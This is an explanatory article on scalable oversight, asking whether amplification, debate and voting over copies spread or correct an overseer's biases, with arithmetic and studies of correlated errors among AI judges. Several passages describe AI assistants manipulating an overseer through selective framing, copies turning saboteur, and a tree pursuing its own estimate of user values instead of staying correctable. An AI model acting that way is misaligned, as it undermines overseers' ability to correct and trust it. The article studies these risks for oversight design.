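# Does amplification spread or correct an overseer's systematic biases?

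## Amplification, distillation and three kinds of error

In AI safety, an overseer is the person or model whose judgment developers use to evaluate or train an AI system. Amplification is any procedure that lets the overseer judge harder questions with the help of copies or assistants. Developers use it to train systems on work that no single person can check. The overseer's judgment, including its mistakes, is then the only standard the system learns from. Some researchers expect amplification to copy those mistakes into every part of the result, while others expect that breaking questions into smaller ones, rechecking answers and hearing opposing arguments will filter most of them out.

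### Why an overseer needs help

A machine learning system needs a training signal, which is a source of labels or scores. In Go, the rules provide it. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can show the right behaviour or at least recognise it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) considered harder tasks that they called "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can do these tasks alone or take in enough of the evidence to judge how well a machine has done them.

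One of their examples is the choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. Developers could train a model to imitate human judgments of the designs, but these may be far from the best available. They could wait to see how the systems perform, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. Or they could use something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, and risk a system that manipulates its users into giving high ratings.

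The problem also arises in more ordinary work. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system is called scalable oversight (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). People most want AI help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgment to know whether the help is any good. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this a dependency trap in *Confirmation bias*.

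### One round of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed to build the missing training signal out of easier questions. Call the person H and the model in training X. On the transit question, one round goes like this:

1. The person receives the question Q, "which design is better?", and does not answer it. They ask a subquestion instead, for example which design costs less in total.
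2. A copy of X answers. The person reads the answer and asks the next subquestion, perhaps about how useful each design is or what could go wrong with it, up to a fixed number. The set of subquestions is the decomposition.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. Training adjusts X so that it produces A directly when it meets Q, with no subquestions at all.

Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification. Step 4 is distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the answers of a slower amplified system. The cycle then starts again with a slightly better X. At first X answers at random, so the person works unaided and can answer only the simple questions. X learns to copy those answers, which lets the person handle slightly harder questions in the next cycle, and the questions keep getting harder from there. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020)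 summarizes the scheme as continually training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to M.

Distillation usually loses some ability. Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, writes a system's ability as X, the gain from amplification as *a* and the loss from distillation as *d*, so its ability after one round is X + *a* − *d*. A round is worth running only if *a* exceeds *d*. This formula covers only ability, so it doesn't show whether a bias grows or shrinks over the round.

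To reduce the amount of human time needed, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. H′ then produces most of the training data. If the person makes systematic mistakes when combining answers, an accurate H′ will reproduce them.

Iterated amplification most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that alternated between searching through possible moves and training on what the search found. The rules of Go decide who won, so AlphaGo Zero's search had a source of correct answers independent of anyone's judgment. Iterated amplification has no such outside objective. Christiano and colleagues explain that what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, which usually involves both facts and value judgments. If the person combines them in a biased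 way, that bias is therefore part of the target from the start, and X scores well by learning it.

Their experiments provide little evidence about that danger. They trained X on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and it learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, and questions at the lowest level automatically received the correct answer, so the experiments did not include a biased overseer.

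### HCH and debate

If the person's helpers were perfect imitations of the person, the result would be HCH ("Humans consulting HCH"), an idealised tree in which a person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies who can do the same. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of choosing where to go on holiday in an interview with Daniel Filan. One copy looks up flight prices, another the climate and another the travel restrictions, and the person at the top decides. Nobody could build the full tree, since it may be infinite, but it serves as a model of what a person would answer with far more time and resources. The reasoning for trusting it, as Barnes described it, is that a tree made entirely of people trying to give a good answer should give answers in line with what people want. Most of the dispute about biases is over whether people who try to give a good answer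 will succeed.

In debate, the adversarial variant, two AI systems argue opposing sides and the overseer judges which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training both debaters to win should push them towards honesty. HCH works through the whole tree of subquestions, while a debate follows one path down it, pursuing whatever the two sides still dispute until they reach something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues regard the two methods as closely related, but they differ in who chooses the subquestions, which matters for biases. In the standard form of amplification, the human or a model of the human chooses them. In a debate, the choice falls to an opponent with a strong incentive to find weak points. An overseer who would never think to ask about construction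 delays may therefore still hear about them in a debate, though the overseer must then believe what they hear.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a city asks an official to estimate the yearly benefit of a new tram line, in millions of euros. The official does this four times, forgetting the earlier attempts each time, and writes down 115, 138, 122 and 125. The average is 125.

The scatter around 125 is random error, which varies from one judgment of the same question to the next and averages to zero. Human judgments contain a lot of it. An article about the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, mentions doctors who reach opposite prognoses from the same information and judges who pass very different sentences for the same crime (UnHerd, 2021). However, a judge who is harsh every day adds to the scatter of a whole court only because milder colleagues offset her.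 In a tree made of copies of that judge, nobody offsets her, so her harshness is no longer random error.

An error is systematic when it recurs in the same direction whenever the same kind of question is judged. Suppose the line would actually bring the people the official has in mind 100 million a year, but the official overestimates passenger numbers on every such project, so the official's figures are 25 million too high on average. The four estimates cluster around 125 million, just as they would if 125 million were right, so the error can't be detected from the estimates alone. A blind spot is a class of questions about which the official is systematically wrong without noticing.

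The third part of the gap comes from people the official leaves out. The line will raise rents along its route, and tenants who have to move will lose 30 million a year between them. The official knows this, could estimate the loss accurately, and does not count it because those tenants are of no concern to the official. This is value-level error: an error in what the overseer cares about or counts as good, as opposed to an error about facts or logic. If the tenants count, the right answer is 70, and the first estimate breaks down as

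115 = 70 (right answer) + 30 (value-level) + 25 (systematic) − 10 (random).

Each part needs a different remedy. Averaging more estimates from the same official will gradually remove the −10, so the average will converge on 125. Irving and colleagues make the same point about machine learning, noting that a model trained to imitate its labels cannot improve on them "except by removing unsystematic errors". Passenger counts from comparable tram lines could expose the 25 but not the 30, because the official has no false belief about the tenants for the counts to correct.

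### Where the border is in dispute

The example makes the line between systematic and value-level error look cleaner than it is. It simply stipulates that the tenants count.

In practice the two are mixed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that values are entangled with so many facts about the world that nobody building a machine learning model can cleanly separate them. The transit example from Christiano and colleagues supports this. They list the interest rate on the city's debt, the return on other uses of the money and "our intrinsic time preferences" under the single heading of how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. A person who gets that trade-off wrong may be misinformed or may care little about the future, and we can't tell which from the final number.

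There is also disagreement about what makes a value wrong. Irving and Askell treat human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". The standard is the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. On this view, if the official would count the tenants after enough thought, neglecting them is an ordinary mistake by the official's own standards, much like the one about the passenger numbers. Irving and Askell accordingly list ethical biases, such as favouring one's own group, in the same item as cognitive ones. UK AISI likewise includes "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error, assuming that an output's quality has a ground truth that someone could in theory know.

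But suppose the official still does not care about the tenants after unlimited reflection. The answer is then wrong only by an outside standard. Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they expect disagreements between individuals and cultures to outlast it. A workable test is to show the overseer the missing consideration and see whether the answer changes. One subquestion in the transit decomposition asks which groups of users each design may serve badly. If it also covered residents, an official who had merely forgotten the tenants would include them, while one who did not care would read the answer and give them zero weight. The test is imperfect because the reaction may depend on who presents the tenants' case and how. Still, it separates errors that information can correct from those it cannot, which is most of what matters for amplification.

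### The argument that amplification spreads bias

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. The copies and assistants share the overseer's dispositions, because they are the overseer (in HCH) or because training has taught them to imitate the overseer.
2. With no ground truth available, a flaw gets corrected only if somebody inside the procedure notices it.
3. Nobody notices a flaw that they share.
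4. So more copies make the answer more confident without making it more correct.

Nguyen offers a good illustration, though for a slightly different purpose. Kim almost never steals for fun. To guard against a rare lapse, Kim may steal only if most of a group of Kim's copies approve. This works well as long as the lapses strike different copies at different times. But if Kim always steals when Kim's crush suggests it, and the crush talks to every copy, the copies all vote for theft. Their errors are then correlated, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same questions. A vote protects against occasional failures but not against an input that reliably causes failure.

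The claim about confidence has some support from research on people working with AI systems. In one of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People checking a model are only a loose parallel to copies checking each other, but the study does show that an extra round of checking can raise confidence in a false answer.

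Premise 3 is the weak one. Two people who share a disposition may not make the same mistake at the same time, and someone who would have been fooled by a whole argument may notice the flaw when they see only one step of it.

### The argument that amplification corrects bias

The optimists start from where biases come from.

1. Many biases arise from the conditions under which people judge: haste, too much complexity, or information from one side only.
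2. Amplification changes those conditions. Small questions reduce the complexity, second looks undo the haste, and an opponent brings up the other side.
3. Once the cause has gone, the bias goes too, or at least the overseer will give it up when somebody points it out.
4. So the amplified overseer is less biased than the same overseer working alone.

Irving and Askell provide much of the material for premise 1. They expect people to answer a direct question mostly with fast, heuristic judgment, and add that people often lack the specialist knowledge a question requires or the capacity to work through it. They suggest that a judge who is biased "but willing to adjust once those biases are revealed" could produce unbiased debates. Recchia and colleagues found a little evidence for this. When participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model, they did better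 on the questions the model had got wrong, although the procedure gave no overall advantage.

The argument is weakest at premise 3 and at the word "many" in premise 1. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. An opponent's rebuttal may not shift this bias. They also leave open whether debate can correct moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and note that one can easily doubt this while accepting that debate works for telling cats from dogs.

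### Where the two arguments part

Both sides can accept that copies resemble the overseer and that people judge less well when rushed. They disagree about whether the overseer's bias persists when the question and context change.

The official's extra 25 million might come from the promoter's brochure, which opens with an optimistic passenger forecast that keeps influencing the official's judgement. A copy who is asked only how many passengers comparable lines carried in their fifth year hasn't seen the brochure, so the error disappears. Or the extra 25 million might come from the official's love of trams, which leads the official to resolve every doubt in their favour. Then the copy estimating passengers rounds up, the copy estimating costs rounds down, and the official who combines the two estimates leans the same way. The unaided official makes the same mistake in both cases, so the size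 of a bias before amplification is a poor guide to its size afterwards. How much of the second kind of bias reaches the top of a tree depends on the tree's structure.

Christiano's research programme, as Nguyen describes it, relies on the inputs that reliably cause failure being rare and complex, like the brochure. It splits up information so that each copy sees only a little, which keeps such inputs from reaching any copy whole. But a crush's whispered suggestion is short enough to reach a copy intact, and splitting up information doesn't remove a bias that needs no input, such as a fondness for trams.

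Irving and Askell suspect that both arguments hold, but for different judges, with debate removing the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and magnifying the biases of those below it. They call this only an intuition and warn that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall below it on many of them. Recent results may fit this pattern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges move towards the truth, while weaker language models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain and sometimes became less accurate.

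## Averaging and voting over copies of the same judge

In the simplest kind of amplification, a developer asks many copies of the overseer the same question, without breaking it into subquestions, and takes the average answer, or the majority answer if the question is yes or no. This doesn't remove the overseer's systematic biases. If it did, there would be little reason to use anything more elaborate. It does reduce random error, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

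### What the average converges to

Suppose n copies of a city official each estimate what a tram line will cost to build. Call the true cost t. Copy number i answers

x_i = t + b + e_i,

where b is the bias that all the copies share and e_i is that copy's own scatter. The scatter averages zero and has standard deviation σ, and the scatters of any two copies have correlation ρ. The error of the average is b plus the mean of the e_i. Squaring it gives b², a cross term with an expected value of zero, and the square of the mean scatter. The last piece contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n². So

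expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Suppose the official's estimates are 10 million euros too low on average (b = −10), with σ = 20 and ρ = 0. A single estimate then has a typical (root mean square) error of √(100 + 400), or 22.4 million. Averaging four copies reduces this to 14.1 million, 25 copies to 10.8 million and 100 copies to 10.2 million, but the error stays above 10 million however many copies are averaged.

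The hundred copies also make the wrong answer look precise. Someone who saw only their estimates would calculate a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 million, but the truth would be five standard errors from the average. The calculation is the same whatever causes b, so b includes any value-level error.

The correlation ρ covers errors that the copies share on one question but that change direction from question to question. If the engineers' report on this tram line contains a misprint, every copy that reads it goes wrong in the same way, and a misprint in the next report may cause an error in the opposite direction. Such errors cancel over many tram lines, but adding copies to judge this one line doesn't remove them, just as it doesn't remove a bias. With ρ = 0.2, the average of a hundred copies has a typical error of 13.5 million, and the average of infinitely many would still have one of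 13.4 million.

Statisticians often express this loss as an effective number of judgments, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the number of independent judgments whose average would have the same scatter. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.2, averaging a panel of any size reduces scatter no more than averaging five independent judges would.

### Majority votes

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability of a correct majority then rises with every two voters added and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

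The theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. If each of 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Adding two votes to an odd number of votes changes the result only if the two sides differ by one vote and both new votes go to the side that is behind. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for the gain from adding them, which has the same sign as p − ½, where p is the probability that a single vote is correct. Extra votes therefore always favour the answer that was already likelier, which is the wrong one on questions where the overseer is wrong more often than right.

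### A judge with a blind spot

Real overseers are good at some questions and bad at others. Suppose each copy of a judge is right with probability 0.7 on 90% of questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 10%, and the copies' errors are independent on any given question. One copy scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. Voting changes this score as follows:

| Copies voting | Right on the ordinary 90% | Right on the other 10% | Right overall |
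|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 73% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% |

Voting raises the overall score by 24 points, which anyone testing the system would count as a success. But on the remaining tenth of the questions, where a single copy was right three times in ten, the vote is almost certainly wrong.

The vote counts don't reveal this. About 71 of the 101 copies agree on the right answer to an ordinary question, and about 71 agree on the wrong answer to a question from the bad tenth. An overseer that bases its confidence on the size of the majority will be equally confident in both answers.

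The copies' votes are not independent across the whole mixture. If one copy gets a question wrong, the question is more likely to come from the bad tenth, so the other copies are more likely to get it wrong too. Condorcet's formula assumes independence, so putting the 66% into it would wrongly predict that a majority of 101 copies is right more than 99.9% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the general problem as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that the votes are independent and that the voters are competent. Voters can look competent when all the questions are pooled, but their votes are then not independent. Sorting the questions finely enough to make the votes independent within each group almost inevitably produces some groups on which the voters do worse than chance.

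Liu shows that as the number of votes grows without limit, accuracy converges to the share of questions on which a single copy is right more than half the time, plus half of any exact toss-ups. Accuracy can rise before it falls to that limit. Take a judge who is right 85% of the time on 60% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One copy scores 67%, five copies 71%, and a very large vote only 60%. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, a 2024 analysis of language models that vote over repeated calls, derives conditions for this rise and fall. It finds that extra calls help on easy queries and hurt on hard ones, so overall accuracy can improve at first and then decline as calls are added. A developer who tests three and five copies and extrapolates to a thousand may be badly wrong.

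### Why copies are the worst voters

Voters' errors can correlate even if the voters never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that voters can share: evidence, concepts and methods, and circumstances such as noise or heat. Two strangers on a jury share the evidence and perhaps the circumstances. Two copies of one person also share education, assumptions and temperament, so only momentary variation distinguishes them.

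The gain from using different people comes from a smaller bias, b, in the formula for averages. Suppose people's biases average −3 across the population, with a standard deviation of 10, so the official with b = −10 is unremarkable. A hundred copies of the official have a typical error of 10.2, as before. A hundred different people have a typical error of √(9 + 100/100 + 400/100), or 3.7, because their individual deviations from −3 mostly average out. The −3 remains because the whole population shares it. If everybody underestimates construction costs, or everybody grew up with the same moral prejudice, adding people from that population doesn't help.

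Giving copies of the same judge different information can also help, because the copies then share less evidence. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers in city council meetings from three presentations of the input. The three versions scored 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% separately and 87.7% by majority vote, a modest gain that came entirely from changing what the model saw.

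Repeating the same call often gains less. In a companion paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) put yes-or-no language questions to three small models several times each. At a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), two answers from one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, differed in correctness on only about 0.6% of examples. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half that rate, so voting was nearly useless there. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports similar results for models that read legal documents. Majority votes over three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of 30 targets.

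Raising the temperature can increase the gain from voting, partly because it adds errors that voting then removes. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on one task, the accuracy of a single call fell, while the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points. On another task, Phi-4-mini at the high temperature trailed Llama at the low one by 0.86 points on a single call but led by 1.04 points after five votes. Developers therefore can't tell from a judge's single-call accuracy how well a committee of its copies will perform, and a less consistent judge may make the better committee.

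Liu also gives a test for whether three votes will beat one. The judge answers each question twice, and both answers are checked. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none, a three-way vote is certain to help on average. The judge in the table passes easily, at 42% and 13%, even though it has a blind spot. But the test requires questions with known answers, and an overseer who needs amplification may not have any that resemble the hard questions.

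### One person asked twice

Psychologists have tested a small version of this with people. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, found that the familiar gain from averaging a crowd's guesses also appears when the guesses come from one person: the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Steegen et al. (2014) found the same in a registered replication, meaning that they committed to their plan before collecting data.

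According to *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014), a blog summary that shares the paper's title, averaging two answers from one person is not nearly as good as averaging one answer from each of two people. The formula predicts this if much of a person's error on such questions is the same each time they answer. The small gain from averaging one person's answers shows that some of the error varies.

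The experiments are an imperfect guide to copies. A person who answers twice may remember the first guess and stay near it, which raises ρ, whereas a fresh copy has no first guess to remember. But a person's mood and circumstances also change between guesses, which lowers ρ, and copies that start from an identical state lack this variation. It isn't clear which effect is larger, but neither changes b.

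### Panels of different AI models

Developers already use panels of AI judges to score other models' output, often mixing models from several companies in the hope that their errors will differ. Researchers have measured how well this works, mostly by checking how strongly the judges' errors correlate across questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so when the models come from the same developer, share an architecture or are individually accurate. The link with accuracy is worrying because it suggests that better models may not solve the problem.

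Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority label among 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one would be expected. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel whose judges had the same error rates but voted independently.

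In about half of the unanimous mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where the annotators saw none, a systematic error common to models from seven families. Unanimity was also weak evidence, because when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task, roughly twice the figure for the models. This probably overstates the humans' advantage a little, because he drew their labels at random from the pool used to define the right answers.

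Newer and stronger models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors correlated at 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4. When a frontier model was paired with a small one, their errors correlated at only 0.07.

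A low correlation between judges does not guarantee a more accurate vote, however. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, the effective number of judges rose to 3.8, but the majority was right on only 91.5% of the general test pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models on their own. The small models made the panel more independent but also made many more errors. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the strong models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and the mixed panel did better than they did, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

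The closest this work comes to testing copies is a pair of Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same experiment. Adding the second judge to a panel contributed the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent judge.

Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the answer keys. Suppose two judges each err independently on 5% of questions, but 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. Measured against that key, their errors correlate at about 0.33 instead of zero. For two judges who err independently on a third of all questions, the same key produces a correlation of less than 0.02. Accurate judges can therefore look more correlated than weak ones even if they share no blind spots. Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise by flipping up to 10% of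 the labels, which barely changed the estimate, but they ran this test on the small models, where the arithmetic predicts little effect. They also say that their experiment does not identify why frontier judges share so many errors.

A similar doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), in which three language models judged 84 cases that another kind of system had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. The wording of the criterion may have clearly pointed to one answer while the official label gave another.

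In practice, panels add little to a good judge, and bad labels can't explain this away. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models on whether they could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the best five. The best panel scored 89.61%, the worst panel 88.82%, and the best single judge 89.55%. The best panel's lead of 0.06 points over the best single judge is about half the standard error of either score, so it may well be due to chance. Laddha and colleagues attribute the small gain to shared mistakes among the top judges, but they support this with the variance formula, not a measured correlation.

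A panel can sometimes outperform all its members even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations whose errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel outperformed every individual judge. It was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but that is still better than one vote if the judges are of similar quality.

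When models differ a lot in quality, a majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. But a vote only counts answers, so identifying the right one when most models are wrong takes ground truth or someone who examines the reasons behind each answer.

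## How errors travel through a tree of delegated subquestions

In a vote, many copies of the overseer answer the same question. In HCH, and in each round of iterated amplification, the copies answer different questions, and one copy's answer becomes another copy's evidence. A wrong answer at the bottom can then mislead every copy above it, but the error may also not matter, or a copy higher up may notice it.

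### One wrong answer on its way up

Suppose the city official wants to know whether a new tram line will attract enough passengers to break even, and passes the question to a copy. That copy asks each of five more copies how many passengers a different comparable line carries per day. The true figures are 18,000, 19,000, 20,000, 21,000 and 22,000, which average 20,000. But one of the five misreads a table and reports 32,000 instead of 22,000, so the first copy calculates an average of 22,000.

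If the line needs 25,000 passengers to break even, the middle copy answers "no" with or without the misreading, and the error stops there. If it needs 21,000, the misreading changes the answer from "no" to "yes", and the official sees no sign that the answer depends on one odd number. A careful middle copy might prevent this by noticing that 32,000 is far above the other four figures and asking somebody to read the table again.

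Now suppose that all five copies read their tables correctly but mistake weekday figures for averages over the whole week, which makes every answer 25% too high. The average is 25,000 and the final answer flips again, but this time no figure looks odd. Comparing the five answers can't reveal the error because they all contain it.

Sums behave similarly. Suppose the official splits the construction budget into 100 items that each cost 1 million euros, and the copies' estimates are 100,000 too low on average, with a scatter of 200,000. The total has a scatter of only 2 million, because the independent errors partly cancel, but it is 10 million too low. As a share of the cost, the random error falls from 20% to 2%, while the systematic error stays at 10%.

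### When every answer has to be right

An average or a sum can be nearly right even if a few of its subanswers are wrong, but a proof or a legal opinion may depend on a hundred subanswers that all have to be right. If each is independently wrong 1% of the time, the whole fails 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

If three independent copies vote on each of the bottom questions (the leaves of the tree), the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the failure rate of the whole tree falls to about 3%. But if every copy errs on the same questions, the tree still fails 63% of the time, despite using three times as many copies.

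Real copies presumably fall somewhere in between. This is how often the whole tree fails when each copy is wrong on 1% of questions:

| Errors that all copies share | One copy per leaf | Three copies per leaf | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 3% | 0% |
| A tenth | 63% | 12% | 10% |
| All | 63% | 63% | 63% |

The middle row corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.1, well below the 0.39 that Kohli measured across nine AI judges. Even so, the shared tenth of errors quadruples the failure rate with three copies, and adding more votes barely lowers it.

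Where the vote takes place also matters. Suppose a copy needs ten subanswers, each wrong 1% of the time. If three copies vote on every subanswer, the combined answer is wrong 0.3% of the time. If three separate teams each combine ten subanswers and then vote on the result, it can be wrong up to 2.6% of the time, although both arrangements use thirty subanswers. One level further up, the figures are 0.03% and up to 13%. Voting on every subanswer therefore makes a tree more reliable as it grows, while voting only on combined answers can make it less reliable, at least when errors are independent and nobody makes a mistake in combining the answers.

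### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a more general remedy called reliability amplification, which combines several agents that usually behave well into a group that fails much less often than any of them. A plain majority vote doesn't work for open-ended tasks, because two good copies of an agent that each design a transit system will rarely produce the same design. In his scheme, three copies discuss the problem and each proposes an answer. They then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals.

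If each of three copies fails independently with probability ε, the chance that two or more fail is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. This is the lowest failure rate the scheme can achieve. When only one copy has failed, the other two have to recognise its proposal as bad, and if they do this only slightly better than chance, the failure rate falls only slightly. They also need a shared idea of what a good answer is, and the failed copy must not be much cleverer than they are, or it may persuade them to accept its proposal.

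The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, like Kim's rare lapses, so it doesn't cover an input that reliably causes failure. Christiano's example in *universality and security amplification* is a clever argument that would turn every copy who read it into a saboteur.

His answer is to split up the information, which works partly by hiding the larger question behind each piece. A copy asked to find the date of an event can't tell whether the date will help decide if the event caused the Great Depression or if it resulted from the Spanish flu. A copy who counts the residents within 500 metres of a street need not know that anybody is planning a tram, so a fondness for trams wouldn't bias the count.

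Hiding the context can make answers worse. Christiano discusses the example of translation, where quality falls if nobody may read the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary.

The method also assumes that failures are rare. Christiano would feel fairly safe relying on a careful overseer to get through 100 million random questions without meeting one that turns them against the group. He is concerned with copies who stop cooperating, so applying this standard to honest mistakes is a stretch, but it shows how different the two problems are, since a bias that affects one question in ten would show up ten million times in that sample.

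### Three biases in the same tree

Some biases come from overload. The official, comparing two designs on forty criteria, loses track and picks whichever is cheaper to build. In a tree, nobody has to compare all forty. One copy compares maintenance costs, another compares waiting times, and the official at the top reads perhaps four summaries. This is the optimists' best case, and their argument seems right here as long as combining the answers is also a small task. If the top step still involves weighing forty things, the official will fall back on construction cost again.

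The official may also know about their own bias. Suppose they have learned that finished projects usually cost 25% more than estimated. They can then instruct every copy to compare estimates with the final bills of similar projects. The copies will do so because they want to be right as much as the official does. Even a check that catches only 80% of errors at the leaves would reduce the failure rate of the hundred-leaf tree from 63% to 18%.

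But copies who see only their own piece may apply the correction twice. If the copies who estimate the items add 25% and the copy who sums them adds another 25%, the total rises by 56%. The instruction also works only if there are records to refer to and the official knows roughly how large the bias is.

Finally, a bias may be one that nobody in the tree recognises. Suppose everyone assumes that tram passengers used to drive, when most of them used to walk or take the bus. The copy who estimates pollution and the copy who estimates congestion both rely on this assumption, so a third copy who compares their reports finds that they agree. Every calculation may be correct, and splitting the problem into small questions does not expose the false assumption. An error of values usually goes unnoticed too, because the copy who decides how much the evicted tenants matter has the same values as the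 official.

A bias may mislead the person at the top even if they don't share it. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's programme, points out that this person learns nearly everything from assistants who summarise information and predict outcomes. By choosing which true things to mention and how to phrase them, the assistants can push the person towards almost any decision. A bias common to all the assistants is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire. The critique doesn't estimate the risk, which depends on how often the person reads the original evidence.

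However, a tree leaves a written record of its subquestions and answers, which a snap judgment does not. An outsider who reads the record could find the assumption about car drivers repeated in dozens of places and ask where it came from, though another copy of the official would probably not notice it.

### Would a tree of copies correct itself as a society does?

A group can also make a larger error than any of its members would. Suppose each copy who passes on a warning understates it by 10%, perhaps to avoid sounding alarmist. After five levels, a risk of 10 million euros reaches the top as 5.9 million, a cut of 41%. This bias grows with the depth of the tree because it acts every time a copy passes on an answer, whereas the bias in the budget items stayed at 10% of the total.

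Christiano gives a stranger example in which one copy is asked "What does the user want?" and another is asked "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question is harmless on its own, but the group now pursues its own estimate of the user's values instead of staying open to correction. He thinks that sensible members are not enough to prevent this, and that whoever designs the questions has to understand which combinations are dangerous. He regards that as an unsolved theoretical problem. He also worries that ideas that spread easily through the group could displace ideas that are true or helpful.

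The natural reply is that human societies are made up of biased people and still correct many of their errors. Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations as evidence for amplification because they often do much better than individuals. They add that copies should be easier to coordinate, with no need to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences.

Much of this applies to copies too, for errors of fact and calculation. Double-entry bookkeeping catches slips even when clerks with the same training make both entries. Checklists and second readings also work among people who think alike.

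But the conflicts that copies avoid help a society find its mistakes. Tenants who are about to lose their homes come to the public hearing even if the official didn't think to invite them. A rival party looks for flaws in the budget because it wants to win the next election. Copies of the official have no such reason to look, and they start from the same sense of what matters. As with averages, using copies loses the benefit of people having different biases.

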